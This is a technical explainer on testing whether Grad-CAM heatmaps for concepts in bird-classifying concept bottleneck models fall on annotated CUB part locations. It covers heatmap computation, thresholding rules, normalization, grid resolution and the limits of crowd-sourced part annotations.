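# Testing whether Grad-CAM heatmaps contain annotated part locations

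## The models tested and how Grad-CAM makes its heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for showing which regions of an image raised one chosen output of an image classifier. It produces a heatmap, a grid of non-negative values that software usually lays over the image in colour. For example, if a classifier of bird photographs gives the feature "black wing" a high score for a picture of a crow, someone may ask whether the pixels of the wing raised the score, or whether the head, the rest of the plumage or the background did. Researchers commonly test this by computing the Grad-CAM heatmap for "black wing", keeping the region where its values are high, and checking whether that region contains the point where annotators marked the wing.

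### Classifiers that score features first

Many of the models tested this way are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of learned numbers that produces one value at every position, and the value is high where the local pattern fits the filter. The values from one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. A layer has many filters, or channels, and produces one feature map for each. The maps become coarser with depth. For example, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in this literature, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 × 7 values, one for every square of 32 × 32 pixels.

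At the end of the network, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. For each output, a final linear layer multiplies each mean by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant (the bias). The result is a logit, a raw score that can be any number. For a yes-or-no feature, the sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes about 88%. For a choice among many classes, the softmax function converts all the class logits together into probabilities that sum to 1.

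In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used models of the form $f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, takes an image $x$ and gives one score for each named concept, such as "black wing". The second part, $f$, predicts the class from these scores alone. A user who sees that a concept score is wrong can overwrite it and get a new class prediction. For birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts, covering features such as wing colour and beak shape, and the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

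They trained the two parts in several ways. In an independent model, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. A sequential model trains $g$ the same way but trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ predicts. A joint model trains both parts at once, minimizing the species error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, with $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test images, the independent model 24.0%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. All the bottleneck models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong.

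That low concept error does not show whether the wing raised the score, because Koh and colleagues assigned the concept labels by species. The individual annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow photograph was labelled "black wing", whether or not the wing was visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model can then reach perfect concept accuracy by recognizing the species and looking up its concepts. They compared the species-level labels with annotators' judgements of each image and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They argue that models that match the species-level labels far more often than that must be predicting some concepts from cues to the species. The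 82% is only an approximate ceiling, because a single crowd worker judged each image and some of the disagreement is that worker's error.

The usual architecture does not prevent such shortcuts. It averages each feature map over the whole image, which discards the location of the high values, and every concept logit draws on the averages of all the maps. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, suspect that this pooling leads concepts to learn from unrelated regions. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, gives the example of a throat-colour score that depends on a patch of wing because the patch happens to predict throat colour well enough.

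### From class activation maps to maps of concepts

The heatmaps go back to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They considered networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Such a network averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum first and averaging afterwards gives the same score, and produces a grid on the way:

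$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c\,A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links this map to class $c$. Apart from the bias and a constant factor, the grid values sum to the class logit, so each value is the contribution of one position. Zhou and colleagues called the grid a class activation map (CAM).

Training such a network requires no location labels, but its heatmaps can still locate objects. On CUB, a box around the hot region matched the annotated box around the whole bird in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. A heatmap that locates a whole bird may still be too coarse to distinguish its wing from its head.

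CAM works only for networks with particular final layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of several well-known networks and retrain them. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016, usually cited as 2017) replaced the weights $w_k^c$ with gradients, which can be computed for any convolutional network without retraining. They also showed how a heatmap can expose a shortcut. A network they had trained on search-engine images to tell doctors from nurses was less accurate on new images than on search-engine images, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Most of the doctors in the training images were men, and nearly all the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

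Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heatmaps for the concepts in the bird models, using three methods other than Grad-CAM. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gives every pixel a value by adding up the gradients of the concept score along a path of images from a baseline, here random noise, to the photograph. They also used plain pixel gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages such gradients over noisy copies of the image. For "wing pattern", they averaged separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, and the result covered the entire bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", none of the three methods marked the leg in either model.

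Later work on concept bottlenecks regularly cites these maps as evidence that concept scores do not come from the parts they name. That evidence is thinner than the citations suggest, because it consists of a handful of pictures from the training set, all with correct concept predictions. Margeloiu and colleagues did not count how often the maps miss the part. They nevertheless concluded in their abstract that the concepts correspond to nothing semantically meaningful in the image. In the body of the paper, they wrote more cautiously that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks.

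*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) repeated the analysis with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards through the layers to assign each pixel a share. Some maps again covered the whole bird, and others highlighted the eye for concepts unrelated to eyes. Because this technique works differently from Integrated Gradients, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of one method, but it is also based on example images.

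Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap for the concept "forehead::gray" in a photograph of a bird, and the heatmap lay on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the photograph, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. In this image, both results suggest that the model relied little on the forehead. Huang and colleagues also computed scores from Grad-CAM heatmaps over many images, as did Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*.

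### Localization, faithfulness and "attention"

Margeloiu and colleagues' doubt about their own tools rests on the difference between two properties of a heatmap, localization and faithfulness. Localization is how closely the heatmap matches the location of a human annotation. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model's output depends on. If a model predicts "black wing" from the crow's head, a heatmap on the head is faithful but has poor localization, while a heatmap on the wing would have good localization but misrepresent the model. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) list separate families of measurements for the two properties and warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful.

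Checking whether a heatmap contains an annotated part measures localization. Measuring faithfulness requires probing the model in some other way. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how far the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that works at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak.

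Papers on heatmaps often use the word "attention" loosely to mean influence on the output. Margeloiu and colleagues write that the wing concept "attends to the entire bird", and Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call the heatmap an attention map. In transformers, however, attention is a specific calculation in which the network compares a query vector with a key vector for each image patch, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors.

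Ramachandram's bird model uses this second kind of attention. It has a query for the wing, and the score for "has_wing_color::black" depends only on the mixture that this query produces. The model uses its attention weights to calculate the score, whereas an analyst computes a Grad-CAM heatmap afterwards and can do so for a network without attention layers.

### The calculation step by step

The analyst first picks the output to explain, whose value we call $y$. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable output, meaning one that has a well-defined rate of change when the feature maps change slightly. For the question about the wing, $y$ is the logit of the concept "black wing". Using the logit of the class "crow" would instead show which regions raised the crow score through all the concepts together. In a model such as that of Jeon and colleagues, where the class logit is a weighted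 sum of concept logits, the class heatmap is the same weighted sum of the concept heatmaps, as long as one adds them before removing negative values. A hot region in the class heatmap may therefore come from the black wing, the black beak or any other concept that raises the crow score.

Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit rather than the probability. For a single concept with a sigmoid, the choice changes only the overall scale of the heatmap, since the sigmoid multiplies every gradient by the same positive factor. The choice matters more with softmax, because a class probability also rises when the logit of a rival class falls. A heatmap made from the probability would therefore also include regions that lower the rivals' logits.

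Grad-CAM usually makes its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that deep layers respond to high-level patterns such as object parts, and that this is the last layer to retain spatial information. Localization got steadily worse as they took heatmaps from shallower layers of two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. But the last convolutional layer has a coarse grid, with 14 × 14 positions in VGG-16 and 7 × 7 in the ResNet-50 models that Jeon and colleagues tested.

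The analyst then runs the image forward through the network, which fixes the feature maps and $y$, and runs one backward pass from $y$ to the chosen layer. The learned weights of the network stay as they are. The backward pass yields the gradient $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every position of every feature map, the rate at which $y$ changes when that one value rises slightly. Averaging over the $Z$ positions of a map gives a single weight for the map:

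$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The sign of $\alpha_k$ shows whether, on average, more of the pattern in map $k$ raises the score for "black wing" (positive) or lowers it (negative). Selvaraju and colleagues also tried using the largest gradient instead of the average. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this raised the share of images with a wrong top class or a badly placed box only slightly, from 59.65% to 59.96%.

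With the weights in hand, the analyst multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to 0:

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU so that the heatmap shows only evidence for the chosen output. Negative values tend to mark other classes in the picture, and without the ReLU the error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the ReLU also sets regions that count against "black wing" to 0, the same value as regions with no effect. To show the regions that count against an output, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

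In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, each value in a feature map contributes $1/Z$ of itself to the mean, and the linear layer multiplies the mean by $w_k$. The gradient is therefore $w_k/Z$ at every position, as Draelos and Carin show. Averaging these identical gradients loses no information, so Grad-CAM gives the same grid as CAM apart from the constant $1/Z$ and the ReLU. This also holds for the concept logits of the standard bottleneck model in the layout that Huang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues describe, which has a linear concept layer. In networks with further layers between the feature maps and the output, the gradient can differ from position to position, and averaging can then make the heatmap mark places that the model did not use.

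Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation. This gives each pixel an average of the four nearest grid values, weighted by how close they are. The enlarged heatmap looks smooth but has no more detail than the grid. Laying it over the photograph assumes that a position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the image.

### A worked example

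Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each with 4 × 4 positions:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&1&0\\0&2&3&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&2&1\\0&1&4&2\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The photograph shows a crow. Its head is in row 1, column 2, and the point annotators marked as the wing is in row 2, column 3. The chosen output is the logit of "black wing". The backward pass gives average gradients of $\alpha_1=1$ for the first map and $\alpha_2=0.25$ for the second.

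Each position of the heatmap is then the value in $A^1$ plus a quarter of the value in $A^2$. At the head this is $4+0.25\times 0=4$. At the wing point it is $3+0.25\times 2=3.5$. In row 3, column 3, where the second map has its peak, it is $1+0.25\times 4=2$. The whole grid is:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&1&0\\0&2.25&3.5&0.25\\0&0.25&2&0.5\\0&0&0.25&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No sum is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. If the second weight had been −0.5, the sum at row 3, column 3 would have been $1-2=-1$, and the ReLU would have set it to 0.

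For a pooling model, one can check the heatmap against the score. There are 16 positions, so gradients of 1 and 0.25 imply weights of $w_1=16$ and $w_2=4$ in the linear layer. The means of the two feature maps are $11/16=0.6875$ and $12/16=0.75$. The weighted sum is $16\times 0.6875+4\times 0.75=14$, which equals the sum of the heatmap's 16 values. With a bias of −12, the logit would be 2, giving "black wing" a probability of about 88%. Of the 14 points before the bias, the head's position contributes 4, or 29%, and the wing point's position contributes 3.5, or 25%.

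On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each of the 16 positions covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Interpolation gives the pixel at the centre of the head's square the value 4 and the pixel at the centre of the wing point's square the value 3.5. The two squares touch only at a corner, where the enlarged heatmap's value is the mean of the four surrounding values, $(4+1+2.25+3.5)/4$, or about 2.69. The heatmap therefore has a hot spot on the head, a slightly cooler one around the wing point, and a shallow dip between them.

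## Turning the heatmap into a region

A heatmap has a value at every pixel but no edge, so the analyst has to draw one before testing whether a part point lies inside it. In the worked example, the heatmap for "black wing" reaches 4 at the crow's head and 3.5 at the wing point, and the rule for drawing the region determines whether it includes the wing point.

### Rules for drawing the region

One rule keeps every pixel whose value is at least a chosen fraction $t$ of the heatmap's maximum:

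$$R_t=\{\,p : L(p)\ \ge\ t\cdot\max L\,\}$$

Here $L(p)$ is the value of the enlarged heatmap at pixel $p$. Jeon and colleagues set $t=0.5$ for birds, other animals, cars and skin lesions. The rule predates concept bottleneck models and goes back to experiments on locating whole objects. Zhou and colleagues kept the values above 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Both groups then drew a box around only the largest connected piece of the region, because the ImageNet localization task requires boxes. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), a later paper on locating objects, gives 0.2 as the preset threshold in several earlier works.

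A percentile rule fixes the size of the region instead. The analyst picks a share $q$ of the image, say the hottest 10% of the pixels, and keeps everything at or above the value $Q_{1-q}$ that separates these pixels from the rest:

$$R_q=\{\,p : L(p)\ \ge\ Q_{1-q}\,\}$$

Except when pixels tie at the cutoff, every concept then gets a region of the same area, whether its heatmap is sharp or flat. After the ReLU, a heatmap can be 0 over most of the image. The cutoff may then also be 0, in which case every pixel qualifies and the rule fails.

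Another option is to find the peak, the pixel $(x^*,y^*)$ with the highest value, and draw a square with sides of $b$ pixels around it:

$$R_b=\{\,(x,y) : |x-x^*|\le b/2,\ |y-y^*|\le b/2\,\}$$

Huang and colleagues use a 90 × 90 pixel box, which would cover about 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The box depends only on the location of the peak, so a second hot spot that is almost as strong has no effect on it.

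The pointing game uses only the heatmap's peak and counts a hit if the peak falls on the annotated target. A single pixel will almost never coincide with a single part point, so this rule needs either a target with an area, such as a box or an outline, or a tolerated distance. *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps* (2016) used a similar rule, checking whether the centre of the strongest response lay inside the object's box, and noted that this doesn't capture the extent of the localization.

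The rules give different results on the worked example. The table is for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with the wing point assumed to be at the centre of its square.

| Rule | Region | Contains the wing point? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.2 of the maximum | Five of the 16 squares | Yes |
| At least 0.5 of the maximum | Four squares, including head and wing point | Yes |
| At least 0.9 of the maximum | The head's square only | No |
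| Hottest quarter of the squares | The same four squares as at 0.5 | Yes |
| Box of 90 × 90 pixels around the peak | The head's square and a margin | No |
| Peak alone | One point on the head | No |

The value at the wing point is 87.5% of the maximum, so the same heatmap passes the test for "wing" at every fraction up to 0.875 and fails at every higher fraction.

Keeping only the largest piece can reverse the result again. In the enlarged heatmap, every path from the head to the wing point falls to about 2.76 or lower. The cutoff at $t=0.7$ is 2.8, so the region splits into a larger piece around the head and a smaller one around the wing point. The full region contains the wing point, but the largest piece and the box around that piece do not. A box can also add squares that the threshold removed. On the 4 × 4 grid, the tightest box around the four squares left at $t=0.5$ covers six squares,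 including two with values of only 1 and 0.25.

### What dividing by the maximum discards

Raw heatmap values differ greatly from image to image, so a cutoff such as "at least 2" would select half of one bird and nothing of another. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, describe two common remedies. Max normalization divides each heatmap by its highest value. Min–max normalization first subtracts the lowest value, so that every heatmap runs from 0 to 1:

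$$\hat L(p)=\frac{L(p)-\min L}{\max L-\min L}$$

Both remedies discard the overall strength of the evidence, so the region shows only where the evidence is strongest relative to the rest of the image. Suppose the values in the two feature maps of the worked example were a hundredth as large. The 16 positions would then contribute 0.14 points to the logit instead of 14. With the bias of −12, the logit would be −11.86, and the model would give "black wing" a probability of about 0.0007%. At half of the maximum, the region would still consist of the same four squares.

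This also happens with real models. Some of the example pictures that Jeon and colleagues print show regions for concepts with negative scores, which the model had predicted to be absent. In the extreme case, the heatmap is 0 everywhere and its maximum is therefore 0, so every pixel meets the condition $L(p)\ge t\cdot\max L$ and the region covers the whole image, unless the software treats this case separately.

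Selvaraju and colleagues kept some of the lost information in a variant of the pointing game. They made heatmaps for a network's five highest-scoring classes and rejected a class if its heatmap's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the picture counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this test, and a rival method scored 60.30%. A test of parts could likewise require a minimum heatmap value, or a positive concept score, before drawing a region.

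Max and min–max normalization give the same region whenever the heatmap's lowest value is 0, which the ReLU often ensures. They differ when the whole heatmap is positive. If its values run from 3 to 4, a cutoff at half the maximum keeps the entire image, while the same cutoff after min–max normalization keeps only the values from 3.5 up. A paper may not have used the version it describes. Choe and colleagues compared earlier papers with their published code and found that the paper on CutMix, a training method that pastes patches of one image into another, describes max normalization, but its code uses min–max. Both use a threshold of 0.15.

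### What enlarging the grid adds

In ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, the centres of neighbouring squares are 32 pixels apart in the image, and interpolation makes the values change gradually between them. Suppose that one square has the value 1 and all its neighbours have 0. The enlarged heatmap then falls steadily from 1 at the square's centre to 0 at 32 pixels away, measured horizontally or vertically. The edge of the region lies about 3 pixels from the centre at a threshold of 0.9, 16 pixels at 0.5, and 26 pixels at 0.2. Across these thresholds, the region's width varies from about 6 to 51 pixels, although the network computed only one value for the square.

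An edge in the enlarged heatmap is therefore uncertain by tens of pixels, which matters little for a whole bird but a lot for a beak or an eye. Jeon and colleagues ran into this limit in a different analysis. They matched each grid position to a point in the photograph and looked for points inside a part's annotated box. Some boxes contained no points, and they suggest this is because those boxes were very small.

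Zhou and colleagues blamed a coarse grid for poor boxes even on whole objects. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, got the class or the box wrong in 60.1% of ImageNet images. A modified version with a 14 × 14 grid got 56.4% wrong, although it was worse at naming the class. It also had a different final convolutional layer, so the finer grid may not explain the whole gain. Larger photographs do not help if the grid grows in proportion. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) used 448 × 448 pixel bird photographs and a network with a 14 × 14 final grid, so each square still covered 32 × 32 pixels.

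### How much the threshold decides

The best evidence on thresholds comes from weakly supervised object localization, in which a network learns only from class labels and must then locate the object. After CAM, researchers proposed a series of methods meant to spread the heat over the whole object instead of its most distinctive part. Reported accuracy on the CUB birds rose from 49.4% to 62.3%, where an image counts as correct only if both the species and the box are right. Choe and colleagues argue that much of the field's apparent progress was illusory. They retrained CAM and five later methods with three network architectures on three datasets, and gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning. Averaged over these combinations, the best later method scored 64.0% and CAM scored 63.8%.

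The fixed threshold explains part of the discrepancy. A method that spreads the heat more widely produces a larger region at 0.2, which may match the object's box better, but CAM may produce an equally good box at a different threshold. Choe and colleagues also blame differences in training settings and in how much annotation earlier papers had used for tuning.

They proposed two measures that do not depend on a preset threshold. MaxBoxAcc tries all thresholds and reports the share of images with a matching box at the best one:

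$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}_n(t),B_n)\ge 0.5\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $B_n$ is the annotated box of image $n$, and $\mathrm{box}_n(t)$ is the box drawn from its heatmap at threshold $t$. IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The best $t$ is the same for all images in the dataset. Where annotators outlined the object, a second measure, pixel average precision, uses every threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of the region that lies on the object) against recall (the share of the object that lies in the region).

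*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, reports that the best thresholds differed greatly between datasets and architectures, while the methods' scores on the new measures did not differ significantly. The new measures still depend on the normalization, because a shared threshold affects each image differently once the heatmaps are rescaled. CutMix averaged 0.5 points below CAM under min–max normalization but 0.2 points above it under max normalization.

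*Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends Grad-CAM to networks that place similar images close together instead of assigning classes, and tests a range of thresholds for drawing boxes around the CUB birds. Accuracy was 79.7% at a threshold of 0.2 and stayed above 75% from 0.15 to 0.25, so a small error in the threshold made little difference. But this range is narrow, the targets were whole birds, and these results come from the test images themselves. They give no reason to expect that a threshold of 0.5 would be equally safe for wings and beaks.

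Larger errors can greatly reduce accuracy. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a model's settings and threshold without any boxes drawn by people. Existing programs suggest boxes for a set of validation images, and a selection step that uses CAM's peak picks one box per image in place of the annotation. The table gives CAM's accuracy on the CUB birds, measured against the true boxes, for three kinds of validation boxes. Within each row, only the source of the threshold changes.

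| Boxes on the validation images | Threshold chosen on the test images | Threshold chosen on the validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Region proposal network | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Selective Search | 69.9% | 28.0% |

Boxes suggested by Selective Search, an older method, had an average IoU of about 40% with the true boxes, compared with 71% for the region proposal network. CAM lost more than half of its accuracy when the threshold was chosen using the Selective Search boxes. With good validation boxes, the loss was about one point or less, so a threshold can work well on new images of the same kind.

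Kondapaneni and colleagues used targets closer to wings and beaks. An annotator outlined features that experts use to tell similar birds apart, such as the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, in 300 photographs of five species. For each heatmap method and species, they tried seven thresholds between 0 and 250 on a scale that ends at 255, and kept the one with the highest average IoU on a held-out subset. For Grad-CAM, the best threshold was 100 (39% of the scale) for the cedar waxwing, 150 (59%) for the Bohemian waxwing and 200 (78%) for the three sparrows. Their own method did best at 25 or 50. A single threshold for all methods would have favoured some over others.

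Kondapaneni and colleagues explained species predictions, made Grad-CAM heatmaps from every convolutional layer, and scored each feature by its best-matching heatmap, so these values are not recommendations for a test on concept scores. Still, the thresholds are well above the 15% and 20% used for whole objects, as expected for smaller targets.

### Whether to tune on annotations

Choe and colleagues object to much of the tuning in earlier work. One group had chosen its threshold by looking at a few example results, and others had compared settings on the test images. Both practices use location information, although the methods are supposed to learn from class labels alone. Choe and colleagues therefore collected about 1,000 new bird photographs, five per species, and drew boxes on them for tuning, so that the test images are used only for the final score. They then trained a simple network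 directly on these boxes. It reached an average of 92.0% on the birds, compared with 70.8% for the best heatmap results. For someone who has such boxes and only wants to find birds, training on them therefore works better than using heatmaps.

A test of concept models instead checks whether the heatmap lies on a part, such as the wing, whose location is already known. Tuning the threshold until the regions agree with the part points would make the model look better than it is, even with separate images for tuning. Inclusion, the share of tested concepts whose region contains the part point, is especially easy to inflate. Lowering $t$ can only enlarge the region, so it never reduces Inclusion, and at $t=0$ the region is the whole image and every concept passes. Picking the best threshold makes sense for box accuracy and IoU because they penalize regions that are too large.

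A fixed threshold avoids this problem but does not treat all models equally. A flat heatmap has more pixels above half its maximum than a sharply peaked one, so a model with flatter heatmaps gets larger regions and passes more often. The training settings can also be tuned. Jeon and colleagues chose the rival models' settings by accuracy on validation images. They chose their own model's settings mainly by accuracy too, but also considered how effective and reliable its explanations were.

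One can avoid choosing a threshold by dividing the heatmap's value at the part point by the heatmap's maximum. For the wing in the worked example, this ratio is 0.875. The region contains the part point exactly when $t$ is no higher than the ratio, so the ratios of all tested concepts give Inclusion at every threshold. Flat heatmaps still have an advantage, since a heatmap with the same positive value everywhere has a ratio of 1 for every part. A report therefore has to give the region's size alongside the ratio, or alongside Inclusion at any single threshold.

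## Part annotations as the standard of the right place

After turning the heatmap for "black wing" into a region, the analyst needs to know where the wing is. For birds, this information usually comes from the CUB dataset, which has part locations for every photograph.

### How crowd workers marked the birds

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered the photographs for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* from Flickr and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filter and annotate them. Most of the 200 species have 60 photographs. Each photograph has a box around the bird, the locations of 15 parts, and answers for 312 yes-or-no attributes. The attributes form 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Koh and colleagues got their 112 concepts by dropping the attributes that their majority vote assigned to too few species.

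The 15 parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. Five workers marked each part in each photograph, and Wah and colleagues took the median of the five locations, which limits the effect of a stray click. If the horizontal positions of five clicks on a wing are 100, 102, 105, 108 and 190, the median is 105, while the mean would be 121. The README in shiyegao's GitHub copy of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* defines the stored location as the centre of the part. A flag next to it is 1 if the part is visible and 0 otherwise.

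Wah and colleagues warn that part locations and attributes are more error-prone and subjective than species labels. They therefore measure the error of a predicted location in standard deviations of the workers' clicks on that part. An average worker is off by about 1 standard deviation, and their automatic part detector was off by 2.47. In *Localizing by Describing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2016) count a predicted location as correct if it lies within 1.5 standard deviations of the annotated one. This tolerance reflects how closely people agree on the centre of a wing rather than the wing's size, so it is small if all five workers click nearly the same spot on a large wing.

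CUB's part coordinates refer to the original photograph, so the analyst has to adjust them when scaling or cropping the image. In a photograph of 500 × 500 pixels, a typical size in CUB, a wing point at (300, 200) moves to about (134, 90) when the image shrinks to 224 × 224. Cropping can also cut off a part that CUB still lists as visible.

Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, such as those tested by Huang and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues, may therefore have seen some of CUB's test images.

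### What points, boxes and masks leave out

A part annotation marks a wing with a single pixel at its centre, although the wing covers many pixels. A region that covers the outer half of a spread wing but stops short of its centre therefore fails the test, while a region that covers the whole breast and just reaches the centre of the wing passes.

If the bird is small in the photograph, a region of a given size can contain the points of several parts. Huang and colleagues therefore crop each photograph to the bird's bounding box and resize all the crops to the same size before they check whether the annotated part lies inside their 90 × 90 pixel box.

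A box around a part records its extent only as a rectangle, so a box around a diagonal wing also contains some of the belly or the sky. CUB has no part boxes, so Jeon and colleagues annotated their own points and boxes on 300 images from each of their bird, animal and car datasets, and on 100 images of skin disease.

*Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020), a paper on recognizing species from their attributes, instead makes boxes from CUB's points. Each part box is centred on its point and is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the box around the bird. This requires no new annotation, but all the part boxes on a bird are the same size. If the bird's box measures 160 × 120 pixels, the eye and the wing both get a box of 40 × 30 pixels, which is far too large for the eye and probably too small for a spread wing.

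A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the part, so it follows the part's outline. Drawing masks is slow, and CUB has none for parts. The outlines that Kondapaneni and colleagues used cover 300 photographs, about 2.5% of the number in CUB. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) made approximate masks by assigning each pixel to the nearest part point. This places the border between wing and breast halfway between their two points, even if the feathers meet elsewhere.

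Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, transferred the workers' annotations to the grid of the feature maps. For each part, they marked the grid positions where it was visible, then trained a linear classifier to detect the part at each position from the network's features. This standard is no finer than the grid itself, whereas a part point can lie just inside or just outside a region whose edge is uncertain by tens of pixels.

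### Matching concepts to parts

Liu and colleagues count an attribute as describing a part if its name contains the part's name, as "black wing" contains "wing". This gave them 29 attributes for the head, 24 for the wing, 19 for the breast and 40 for the tail. But matching by name leaves out crown colour, which describes the head without using the word "head".

Saralajew and colleagues wrote out a table of matches instead. It includes these cases:

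| Concepts about | Part points |
|---|---|
| The wing | Left wing, right wing |
| The bill | Beak |
| The pattern of the head | Crown, forehead, nape |
| The upperparts | Back, crown |
| The underparts | Belly, breast |
| The underside of the tail | Tail, belly |
| Size, overall shape, primary colour | None (left out of the test) |

The concepts in the last row describe the whole bird, so no part point can be the right place for them. Huang and colleagues also test only concepts that relate to a part. A score from either test therefore applies to only some of the concepts the model uses to predict the species.

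Wings, legs and eyes come in pairs, but "black wing" doesn't specify which one. Saralajew and colleagues use whichever visible point is nearer to the heatmap's peak. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* likewise accepts a match with either wing or either leg. Averaging the two points would be worse, because when a bird is seen from the front, the midpoint between its wings lies on the breast. But accepting either side makes a chance match more likely for a wing than for a tail, because there are two wing points to match.

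None of the 15 points is called "head". Liu and colleagues report that the head positions in the annotations they used normally lie on the forehead, while their model's predictions tended to fall at the centre of the head. A small region around the crow's eye and cheek could therefore be on the head and still not contain the annotated point.

The groups can also be too broad. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* counts the colours of the crown, nape, forehead and eye as features of the head, so a heatmap for "grey nape" on the bird's face can count as correct. Saralajew and colleagues give the nape its own point. Jeon and colleagues include "feather" in their list of bird parts, although feathers cover most of the bird.

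Hidden parts have no usable location, so a test has to skip them. Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept only if its part point was visible, the concept was present, the annotator was at least fairly certain, and the model had predicted the concept. This left about 68,000 image–concept pairs for their model trained on species-level labels. Skipping hidden parts is reasonable, but it discards some informative cases. If the crow's wings are out of sight and the model still gives "black wing" a high score, that score must come from something other than the wing.

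### Whether the photograph shows the concept

Before looking for the black wing, the analyst needs to know whether the photograph shows one. CUB provides two kinds of labels for this. Image-level labels record one worker's answers about one photograph, each with a certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). The class-level file gives, for each species, the percentage of answers in which people considered the attribute present. Koh and colleagues turn these percentages into yes-or-no species labels by majority vote.

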